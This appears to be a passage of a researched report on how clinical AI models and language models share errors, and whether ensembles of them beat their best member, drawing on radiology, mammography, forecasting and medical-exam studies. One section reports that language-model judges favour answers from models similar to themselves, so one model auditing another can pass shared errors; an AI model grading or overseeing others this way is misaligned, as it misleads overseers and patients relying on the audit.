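When the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, evaluation does not reveal the problem. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, but the labelling software records 100 of them as healthy because their signs are subtle. Three models trained on such labels each miss those 100 patients plus an independent 5% of the other 900. Measured against the labels, each model has a sensitivity of 95%, their misses look independent, and the any-positive rule finds more than 99.9% of cases. Each model's actual sensitivity is 85.5%, and the any-positive rule finds only 90% of cases,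 because all three models miss the same 100 patients. A better model that flagged those patients would appear to be raising false alarms, so a developer might reject it.

The software experiments could also miss shared faults. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they could not have detected a fault that all 27 programs shared with the reference program. Bishop reports a case from the nuclear reactor project in which supposedly perfect programs shared a fault because the test they had to pass was wrong. The researchers discovered the fault only when they compared those programs with others.

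Finally, models can learn the same accidental cues. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on X-rays from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34% of images from one system and 1% from the other. A network could identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A pneumonia model trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those systems, but 0.82 on images from a third.

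In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same weakness in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays often came from different sources, so a model could separate them by text markings or how the patient was positioned. Such models looked accurate on images from the sources they were trained on but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

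Later work suggests that removing visible markings is not enough. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance, although a knee X-ray should reveal neither. In mammography, Imaging Technology News (2022) reported that networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the areas radiologists considered important. Some of those details may be real signs of cancer, but radiologists would find that hard to check.

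These studies show how a cue can mislead a model, but not how often products from different companies learn the same cue. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a model can learn to treat a marking that identifies a portable image as a sign of serious disease. Three models that relied on this marking could all miss pneumonia in a patient who walked into the X-ray department, and the hospital could easily mistake their unanimous negative result for reassurance.

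## How often clinical models make the same mistake

Supporters and critics of ensembles agree that shared errors weaken a vote, but they disagree about how common those errors are. The fracture detectors and the six chest X-ray models described earlier shared far more mistakes than they would have by chance. Larger studies of language models, including one that uses radiology questions, help show how general the problem is and whether choosing models carefully can reduce it.

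### Measuring the overlap

The phi coefficient is the usual name for the error correlation used earlier. If two models have error rates e1 and e2, and both are wrong on a share s of patients, then:

phi = (s − e1 × e2) / √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2))

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, is least useful for detecting shared errors when the models are accurate. Suppose two models each get 1% of yes-or-no cases wrong. They agree on 98.02% of cases if their errors are independent and on 100% if they share every error. Agreement differs by only about two percentage points, but the share of cases both models get wrong rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

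Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a correction called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For two models with accuracies a1 and a2 that make errors independently, the expected agreement is a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2). The two fracture detectors agreed on 90.5% of the 998 X-rays, whereas independent products with the same accuracies would have agreed on 79.8%. Their error consistency is therefore 0.53. Phi is also 0.53, because the two measures are equal when the models have the same error rate, and the detectors' error rates were nearly the same. This figure does not show the difference found earlier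 between injured and uninjured patients, so a hospital should also calculate the overlap separately for each group.

Phi can be misleadingly low when one model misses many more cases than the other. In the knee study, BoneView caught only one of the 17 cases of joint fluid that RBfracture missed, so it was almost useless as a backup. Yet phi for the patients with fluid was only 0.42, because BoneView missed 40 cases, most of which RBfracture had caught. With those totals, phi could not have exceeded 0.49 even if BoneView had missed all 17. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of one model's misses the other catches.

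When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Error consistency counts this as agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, does not, and it also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Two models that put the chance of disease at 49% and 51% give opposite answers at a threshold of 50%, but CAPA treats them as nearly identical.

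For groups of three or more models, the simplest measure is the share of cases that every model gets wrong. Synchronized failure includes only the cases where every model gives the same wrong answer.

### Three-model votes on radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured synchronized failure directly in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They used their SaFE-Scale framework to test 34 language models from seven families on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Anyone can download these models and run them locally, and they ranged from very small to some of the largest available.

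Before the tests, a board-certified radiologist reviewed all 865 answer options and labelled an option "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. About a third of the options got that label, and 138 of the 200 questions had at least one high-risk option. The labels let Wind and colleagues separate dangerous mistakes from other mistakes.

Each model answered every question under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, it received only the question and the options. In standard retrieval, software looked up relevant text in Radiopaedia and gave every model the same passage. Two other conditions supplied more elaborate or much longer retrieved material. In the last two, models received a short explanation written by the radiologist, alone or with one distracting sentence added.

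Wind and colleagues also chose four groups of three models in advance and took a majority vote within each. "Dense Mid" combined mid-sized models from different families, and "Frontier" combined very large ones. "Qwen scale" combined three sizes of model from one family, and "Cross scale" mixed families and sizes. The synchronized-failure rates for Cross scale in this table are calculated from the published averages for the four groups.

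| Ensemble | Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Synchronized failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Mid (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B) | Closed-book | 86.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| | Retrieval | 86.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Frontier (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3-675B, DeepSeek-R1) | Closed-book | 85.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| | Retrieval | 87.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen scale (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B) | Closed-book | 80.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
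| | Retrieval | 82.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cross scale (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Large-3-675B) | Closed-book | 80.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| | Retrieval | 86.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Synchronized failure averaged 5.9% in the closed-book condition and 6.5% with standard retrieval. It would be much rarer if the models' errors were independent. The average model in the study got 26.5% of the closed-book questions wrong, so three independent models with that error rate would all be wrong on 1.9% of questions. If they also picked at random among three wrong options, they would all choose the same wrong answer on only 0.2% of questions. Part of the gap arises because models are more likely to choose some wrong options than others, but a vote still fails when the models agree on a wrong answer, whatever the reason.

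Retrieval reduced the number of wrong votes but not the number that were both wrong and unanimous. Across the four ensembles, the vote was wrong 136 times without retrieval, and in 47 of those cases all three models chose the same answer. With retrieval, the vote was wrong 116 times, and 52 of those votes were unanimous, possibly because all three models read the same passage and an unhelpful one could mislead them all. The increase of five is too small to prove this, but a hospital that uses one search system for several models does give them a new common source of error.

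With retrieval, the Frontier ensemble made 18 unanimous errors but only ten high-risk errors in total, so at least eight of the unanimous errors were not high-risk. Wind and colleagues conclude that many high-risk errors were unanimous, partly because the rates of the two kinds of error are often similar. That is plausible, but the rates could be similar even if the errors occurred on different questions.

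All four ensembles were more accurate than the average of the 34 models, which was 73.5% in the closed-book condition, but they did not reliably beat their best member. Over the 12 combinations of ensemble and condition that Wind and colleagues tested, the vote was on average less accurate than the best member and made more high-risk errors. The comparison favours the best member somewhat, because the team selected it using results on the same 200 questions.

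### A few questions that defeat most models

Many of the high-risk errors occurred on a small group of questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the 34 models chose a high-risk wrong answer in the closed-book condition. On the worst question, about diagnosing a child's neurological condition, every model was wrong and 33 chose a high-risk answer.

These 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but produced about 46% of high-risk errors. They also show how models' errors become linked when some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee described. A typical model made a high-risk error on 12% of questions, so two models would both make one on about 1.4% of questions if their errors were independent. But because of these 15 questions alone, two models drawn at random from the 34 would both make a high-risk error on at least 4.1% of questions.

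When every model gets a question wrong, the question or its official answer may be at fault. Some of the 15 questions may have unclear text or depend on details visible only in the image. A hospital would face the same uncertainty with unanimous errors on real patients, because it would first have to establish the correct diagnosis.

The radiologist's explanations reduced errors much more than voting did. Although their median length was only 32 words, they raised the models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. All 34 models improved on both measures. With a distracting sentence added, average accuracy was still 92.5%, and high-risk errors rose to 3.5%. Synchronized failure in that condition was between 1.5% and 2.0% for the Dense Mid, Frontier and Qwen scale ensembles, far below their closed-book rates.

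A hospital could not expect such a large gain, because the radiologist knew the correct answers when writing the explanations. Standard retrieval, which is closer to what a hospital could use, raised average accuracy only to 76.0% and reduced high-risk errors to 9.6%. The radiologist also wrote the explanations to support the official answers, so they cannot be used to check whether a disputed official answer was right. Still, the gain suggests that many shared errors come from missing information, and that supplying it can correct several models at once.

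The exact rates may not apply to other clinical tasks, because the test used written descriptions instead of images and the models chose from a list instead of proposing a diagnosis. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so the differences between ensembles often come from fewer than ten questions. The danger labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist labelled the same options without seeing the first set and agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. This uncertainty affects the high-risk error rates but not synchronized failure, which depends only on the official answers.

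### Shared errors across hundreds of language models

Models also fail together outside those ensembles. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

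On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%. Chance would give only 13% there because most questions had ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

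When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. The difference was about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics such as accuracy. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, but Helm had too little information on architecture for a comparison. A buyer can't always tell whether two models are linked in these ways. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

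More accurate models tended to make the same mistakes more often, even when they had no known connection. On Helm, if both models in an average pair were one standard deviation more accurate, their agreement on errors would be about 13 points higher, a much larger effect than having the same developer. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend when they used CAPA to compare more than 100 open-weight models. More capable models made mistakes more like those of equally capable models from other developers.

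Even if models' errors become more similar as the models improve, the models may give the same wrong answer less often because they make fewer errors. Suppose two older models are both wrong on the same 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on half of those, or 5% of all questions. If their successors are both wrong on only 4% but choose the same wrong answer on 70% of those, they share a wrong answer on 2.8% of all questions. The newer pair is safer, although its agreement is less reliable evidence that an answer is right than its accuracy alone would suggest.

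Part of the trend may also come from the questions. Good models answer the easy ones correctly, so their remaining errors may cluster on questions with one especially plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to correct. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error, because they would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

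Image classifiers show a similar pattern to language models. *Model similarity mitigates test set overuse* reports that classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, agree with each other far more than their accuracy implies. This similarity does, however, make developers less likely to overfit a test set they have all used many times.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues give a separate figure for medicine in their main results. The closest comparison comes from Turkmen and colleagues, who gave largely the same language models general-knowledge questions as well as the medical ones, and also tested a third task, judging whether film reviews were positive. Of the three tasks, errors overlapped least on the medical questions, where the correlation between hidden scores for models from different families was 0.4 to 0.5. It was 0.6 to 0.7 on the general-knowledge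 questions. On the film reviews, the average correlation across all pairs was 0.90.

Shared errors can also distort tests in which one language model marks another's answers. Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judge models they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. A hospital that used one model to audit another could therefore mistake a shared error for a correct answer.

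### Choosing models that fail differently

In SaFE-Scale, ensembles that mixed models from different developers had less synchronized failure than the single-developer ensemble only in the closed-book condition. The rate there was 7.5% for the three Qwen models and averaged 5.3% for the three mixed ensembles. With retrieval, the Qwen rate fell to 5.5%, while the mixed average rose to 6.8%. The comparison is uneven because the Qwen group included a small, probably weaker model and so had more errors that could overlap. With only one single-developer ensemble, the study can't show how much mixing developers affects overlap.

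Infectious disease forecasting has a longer record of combining models from many independent teams. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a hub coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from dozens of groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) examined forecasts from 28 models between April 2020 and November 2021, comparing each forecast's error with that of a simple baseline that assumed the latest observed number would not change.

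The combined forecast's error was 34% lower than the baseline's, but the best single model's was 33% lower. The median model's error was 13% lower. Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 models, each only 5% better than the baseline, could together have reduced the error by 97% if their errors had been independent and no model's forecasts had been consistently too high or too low.

That theoretical figure is too high. Dudley and Eisenberg divide the error by 28, but averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, or about 5.3. The improvement would then be about 82%, which is still far above 34%, so their main point still holds.

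Correlated errors can explain most of the shortfall. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of the forecasting models they compared. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95, and the models fell into a few groups whose members behaved almost alike. Averaging 28 models with a correlation of 0.60 cuts the typical error by only 22%, according to the variance formula given earlier. If each model starts 13% better than the baseline, the combined forecast should be about 32% better, which is very close to the actual result. This match may be partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths.

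Dudley and Eisenberg blame how forecasters choose and reward models. Teams try to minimise their own error, mostly using the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so they arrive at similar models. Dudley and Eisenberg propose rewarding each model for what it adds to the group. Forecasting hubs would publish how much each model improves the combined forecast and how closely its errors track the others'. Hubs could also give more weight to models with unusual errors, or combine similar models first so that a large cluster doesn't dominate.

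A less accurate model can be the better addition to an average if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing model. Suppose a forecast has a typical error of 10 cases. Averaging it with an equally accurate forecast reduces the typical error only to 9.7 if the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a forecast that has a typical error of 12 cases, but whose errors are independent, reduces it to 7.8.

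Dudley and Eisenberg did not test whether their incentives would produce better ensembles, and they acknowledge that correlations can change over time. The scheme would also be harder to run in a hospital, because forecasters learn the true number of cases within weeks, while a hospital may never learn the true diagnosis of a patient whom every model classified as healthy.

### Choosing members by the information they add

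Turkmen and colleagues tested a method for choosing an ensemble from models that already exist. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the model whose answers reveal most about the correct answers.
2. For every remaining model, estimate how much its answer would reveal beyond what the chosen models' answers already do.
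3. Add the model that would reveal the most, and repeat until the ensemble is large enough.

The researchers applied a method for selecting models to their 12 language models, using 80% of the 8,366 medical questions to choose the models and the rest to test them. To combine the answers, they recorded which answer had usually been correct for each pattern of votes. The method selected GPT-5-chat, the most accurate model, first and GPT-4.1 second. It then skipped other OpenAI models and added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were less accurate but came from other developers.

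The resulting five-model ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%. Choosing models purely by accuracy gave 17.0%, no better than GPT-5-chat alone at about 16.9%. Careful selection therefore made the ensemble slightly better than GPT-5-chat, by about 0.6 percentage points, but required five times as many model calls. All of these models have since been superseded, so the size of the gain matters more than the ranking.

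Turkmen and colleagues also tried a rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised any model for giving the same answers as those already chosen, and it worked less well. After GPT-5-chat, it picked a small Llama model with 66.0% accuracy and then GPT-4.1-nano with 66.8%, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Two good models often agree because both are right, so penalising all agreement also penalises accuracy. Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors for the same reason.

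Adding more models eventually made the ensembles worse. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of yes-or-no answers, and Turkmen and colleagues had only about 6,700 questions from which to learn what each pattern meant. On the general-knowledge questions, an ensemble of all 13 models was wrong 17.1% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best model alone. A simpler way to combine the votes would need less data, but a hospital would still need many confirmed diagnoses to learn which models complement each other.

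### One model in five roles

Microsoft took a different approach with its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, which creates a panel from a single language model. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe five roles that the model plays:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks the tests that would best distinguish between them.
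- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the requested tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case started with a short summary, and the doctor or AI had to request any further information. A second language model with access to the full case supplied the findings.

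In this early version of the study, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. With the five roles, its accuracy was 79.9% and the average cost fell to $2,397. A setting designed for maximum accuracy reached 85.5% at an average cost of $7,184. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several developers.

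*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A news report by Park (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, puts MAI-DxO's accuracy in the published version at 83%, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 36% for those who could use textbooks and the internet. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Park also cites TechCrunch's criticism that the doctors were generalists, whereas hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results come from simulations and don't establish a benefit to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

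These results strongly support organising a model's work into roles, but they do not show that the five roles make independent errors. Role-play can change what the model pays attention to. A model that settles too early on one diagnosis may find contrary evidence when its next task is to look for it. The roles can also lead it to order a more useful test, which gives the whole panel new information. The radiologist's explanations in SaFE-Scale showed that the right information can correct an error that several models share.

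Having one model play five doctors doesn't give it medical knowledge it never learned. If it has learned a false fact or doesn't recognise a rare disease, Dr. Challenger is likely to make the same mistake as Dr. Hypothesis. Five votes for a diagnosis from such a panel are therefore much weaker evidence than five votes from models with different training.

A single model may offer little variety when it is not assigned different roles. Wind and colleagues asked each of eight models every closed-book question several times, usually 20, allowing some randomness in the answers, and took the most common answer. Average accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. The models mostly repeated their first answers, including the wrong ones. Assigning roles also changes the instructions, so it may produce more variety, but the accuracy figures for MAI-DxO do not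 show how much.

In the early version of the study, the o3 model both powered the main version of MAI-DxO and judged whether the system's diagnoses were correct, which could have biased the marking towards MAI-DxO in the way that Goel and colleagues describe. Two safeguards reduce this concern. The o3 judge was given the correct diagnosis and a detailed marking guide, and doctors independently marked 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 from human participants. The doctors disagreed with o3's marking on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and thought it was too strict in four of those.

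## Whether a combination beats its best member

Models that share many mistakes can still be worth combining if the ensemble outperforms its best member. Studies often report such a gain, but many compare the ensemble with too weak a baseline or test the two under different conditions.

### What a fair comparison needs

Lowering a single model's threshold will make it find more disease. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) tested 11 mammography models on screening examinations from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). At one threshold, the model with the highest AUC found 52.4% of the cancers and flagged 7% of the cancer-free examinations. At a lower threshold, it found 82.6% of the cancers but flagged 34.9% of the cancer-free examinations.

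An any-positive ensemble increases sensitivity but also produces more false alarms, so comparing sensitivities alone will nearly always favour the ensemble. It is fairer to set the best single model's threshold to match the ensemble's specificity, then compare how many cancers each finds. Comparing specificities at the same sensitivity works equally well.

The test patients must also be ones the researchers did not use to choose the members, weights or thresholds. Otherwise, the ensemble's measured performance will partly reflect luck. Picking the best single model on the test patients inflates that model's measured performance too, though usually less, because there are far fewer single models than possible groups. The single model must also be a member of the ensemble in its final form, since beating an earlier version proves little.

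*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much luck can add to a combination's score. The team tested 21 language models on 359 multiple-choice bioengineering questions. The best model got 90.0% right, as did a vote of the top three, while votes of the top five and top seven got 91.1%. The team then tried every possible group of three, five or seven models, nearly 138,000 in all. The best group got 92.5%, and one of its five members was a very small Qwen model.

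Ye and colleagues call that result an upper bound because they chose and scored the group on the same questions. Luck can easily produce a gap of 2.5 points. If 100 unrelated groups all had a true accuracy of 90%, the luckiest would typically score nearly 94% on 359 questions. The groups in the study shared members, so their scores would vary less, but there were many more than 100 of them.

### The DREAM mammography challenge

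The best-known medical evidence for pooling comes from the Digital Mammography DREAM challenge, a public competition that ran from 2016 to 2017. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition, which drew 126 teams with more than 1,100 members in total. The main data were 144,231 screening examinations of 85,580 women at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health care provider. Of these women, 952 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

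The teams could not view or download these images. They submitted software, which the organisers trained and tested behind a firewall, and each team could get at most nine scores from the practice data. The organisers kept 30% of the data for the final evaluation. Thirty-one teams reached this evaluation, and their median AUC was 0.611. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.855 using only the current mammogram. When algorithms could also use earlier mammograms and clinical details, the best AUC was 0.858.

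The organisers then invited the eight best teams to refine their algorithms together. Each algorithm scored every examination from 0 to 1, and the organisers stacked the algorithms by combining their scores with a logistic regression, a formula that turns several weighted inputs into one probability. They fitted the weights on the training data and applied the ensemble only once to the 25,657 women in the final evaluation, 283 of whom had cancer.

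They also built a second ensemble that took the radiologist's decision as another input, coded as 1 for recall and 0 for no recall. This table gives each system's specificity at the radiologists' sensitivity, with its AUC in brackets. The last column comes from Hsu and colleagues.

| | Washington (sensitivity 85.9%) | Sweden, first reader (sensitivity 77.1%) | UCLA (sensitivity 82.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
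| Best single algorithm | 66.3% (0.858) | 88.0% (0.903) | 65.1% (0.828) |
| Ensemble | 76.1% (0.895) | 92.5% (0.923) | 69.7% (0.852) |
| Radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble with radiologist | 92.0% (0.942) | 98.5% (0.942) | 92.5% (0.935) |

In Washington, the ensemble raised false alarms on 23.9% of cancer-free examinations, compared with 33.7% for the best single algorithm. The radiologists found the same share of cancers but raised false alarms on only 9.5% of cancer-free examinations.

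This comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The sensitivity is the same for every system, the ensemble's weights came from data on other women, and the organisers had only one attempt. Its weakness is that the ensemble used algorithms refined in a later phase, when the teams had more training data, whereas the AUC of 0.858 belongs to the winner as it stood at the end of the competition. Schaffter and colleagues acknowledge that another algorithm overtook the winner during the later phase. Some of the gain therefore came from better members, and the published figures don't show how much.

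The Swedish data came from the Karolinska Institute and covered 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women, 780 of whom had cancer. The organisers used this dataset only for testing. The ensemble's AUC was again higher than that of the competition's winner, by 0.020 compared with 0.037 in Washington, but the same objection about the winner applies.

When the radiologist's decision is one of the inputs, the radiologist is the best member, so the combination should be compared with the radiologist. The combination beat the radiologists in Washington, raising specificity by 1.5 percentage points, and the first reader in Sweden, raising it by 1.8. The combination did not improve on the radiologists for women aged 70 and over in either country, or for ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) in Washington.

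Adding the algorithms also did not improve on the joint decisions of two Swedish radiologists, which had a sensitivity of 83.9% and a specificity of 98.5%. With the algorithms, specificity was 98.1%. Schaffter and colleagues suggest that the formula gave the pair too little weight because it had been trained on the decisions of single radiologists.

By the study's estimate, the combination could cut the US recall rate from 9.5% to 8%, sparing more than half a million women a year further tests. But the combination was calculated using radiologists' past decisions. No radiologist in the study saw an algorithm's score, so the result doesn't show how radiologists would respond to one.

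### The same ensemble at UCLA

The UCLA study comes closer to a fair test because it includes every member in its final form. Hsu and colleagues describe the published ensemble as 11 models from six teams. They left the models and the weights from Washington unchanged and ran everything on 37,317 examinations, including 576 with cancer. They oversampled cancers and false alarms and corrected for this in the analysis.

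At the radiologists' specificity of 93.0%, the ensemble found 54.7% of the cancers, compared with 52.7% for its best member and an average of 45.6% for its 11 members. The two-point gain over the best member amounts to roughly a dozen cancers in the sample, and the margins of error overlap widely. Still, the ensemble also did better on AUC and on specificity at the radiologists' sensitivity, so a small gain is more likely than none.

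The comparison slightly disadvantages the ensemble because it uses whichever single model turned out best at UCLA, which was one model for sensitivity at the fixed specificity and another for AUC. A hospital choosing one of the 11 models in advance could have picked one that found only 40% of the cancers. Supporters can fairly claim that the ensemble protects against such a choice, even if it barely improves on the best model.

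The ensemble still fell well short of the radiologists, who found 82.6% of the cancers at the same specificity. Adding the radiologists' decisions to the ensemble gave no improvement over the radiologists alone. In women who had already had breast cancer, this combination had a sensitivity of 59.6%, compared with 85.0% for the radiologists, and its specificity was also lower.

### Ten algorithms under the any-positive rule

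Combining algorithms from a later competition, a mammography challenge that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ended in early 2023, produced a larger gain in sensitivity, but the any-positive rule makes a fair comparison harder. *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer* (Chen, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,537 of the algorithms on mammograms of 5,415 women in the United States and Australia, then used that rule to combine the top three and, separately, the top ten.

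The test scored each breast separately, for a total of 10,830 examinations (RSNA, 2025). The published rates imply that about 2% had cancer, so the last two columns of this table show the expected results for 10,000 breasts, 200 of them with cancer. The third column shows what the sensitivity would be if every member were as sensitive as the top algorithm and their errors were independent.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity if independent | Cancers found | False alarms |
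|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top algorithm | 48.6% | 99.5% | 48.6% | 97 | 49 |
| Any of the top three | 60.7% | 98.8% | 86.4% | 121 | 118 |
| Any of the top ten | 67.8% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 136 | 216 |

The first two additional algorithms cost about three false alarms for each extra cancer. The next seven cost about seven.

If all ten algorithms had been as sensitive as the best one and had made independent errors, together they would have missed about one cancer in 800, but they missed nearly one in three. Lower sensitivity among the other nine could explain only a small part of this gap. If errors were independent, those nine would have needed an average sensitivity of only about 5% for the group to miss so many cancers, and the median across all 1,537 algorithms was 27.6%. Most of the gap must come from cancers that the algorithms missed in common. Their false alarms also overlapped. Ten independent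 algorithms with 99.5% specificity would have had a combined specificity of 95.1%, lower than the actual 97.8%.

One of the cancers that all ten missed was a 6 mm mass with spiky edges in the right breast of a 69-year-old woman. It was visible in both standard views, and a biopsy confirmed invasive cancer. All ten also recalled a 58-year-old woman with a patch of microcalcification, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, but a biopsy showed it was benign. A majority vote or the all-positive rule would have made the same two mistakes.

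Chen and colleagues' abstract does not report the top algorithm's sensitivity at the ensembles' specificity, and their plot shows each algorithm as a single point instead of a curve. The published comparison therefore mixes the effect of combining algorithms with the effect of accepting more false alarms.

A rough calculation can separate the two. If the top algorithm's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cancers and one for healthy breasts, its one published operating point determines all the others. Lowering its threshold until specificity fell to 98.8% would raise its sensitivity to about 61%, and at 97.8% specificity its sensitivity would be about 70%. On that assumption, the top algorithm alone would do as well as the top three combined and slightly better than the top ten.

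Scores usually vary more among cancers than among healthy breasts, so lowering the threshold catches fewer additional cancers. If the curve for cancers were one and a half times as wide as the curve for healthy breasts, the top algorithm would reach 57% and 63%, and the ensembles would gain about four points over it. The figures for the model with the highest AUC at UCLA imply a width ratio of about 1.2, which would reduce the ensembles' gain to about two points, similar to the gain at UCLA. These estimates depend on an assumed curve, but they suggest that most of the 12-point and 19-point rises came from accepting more false alarms.

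Yan Chen, who led the analysis, told RSNA that the team was surprised to find the algorithms "so complementary, identifying different cancers". Chen's explanation fits the calculation. The developers had set their thresholds for high specificity, so each algorithm flagged only the cases it scored highest, and different image features pushed different algorithms' scores above their thresholds. Two algorithms can therefore both score a cancer as moderately suspicious while only one flags it.

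RSNA also describes the ten-algorithm ensemble as close to an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia. That comparison is hard to judge because the test set included only cancers identified at screening. It left out cancers that screening had missed, which count against radiologists in ordinary statistics. Combining algorithms also didn't remove their weaknesses. The top three together found 68.1% of the Australian cancers but 52.0% of the American ones, and 68.0% of invasive cancers but 43.8% of noninvasive ones.

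### Language models on medical exams

A multiple-choice exam has no threshold to adjust, so accuracy is enough to compare a combination with its best member. The other conditions still apply, and when they are met, most of the reported gains shrink to about one percentage point.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models from six developers on 3,076 medical questions. A majority vote of all 12 got 88.0% right and the best single model got 88.3%, a difference well within chance. The vote cost 10.2 times as much to run as the best single model. When they searched every possible group, the best one had four members and got 89.4% right, at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model. They chose that group using the same questions they scored it on, so its 1.1-point lead is an upper limit on the gain from voting.

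Weak members were part of the problem. The six smaller models voting together scored 85.1%, while one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 86.8% alone. Another of the six was right only about 65% of the time, and when most of the weaker models chose the same wrong answer, they outvoted DeepSeek V4 Flash. All 12 models were wrong on 107 questions, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those.

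*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) presents voting more favourably. Its most accurate vote combined three models and got 78.9% right, compared with 77.7% for the best single model. But votes by other combinations of the models got as little as 72.2%, so a hospital would have had to know which models to combine. The paper calls the gains moderate. The SaFE-Scale votes described earlier were on average less accurate than their best members. Turkmen and colleagues gained about 0.6 points on questions they had kept for testing.

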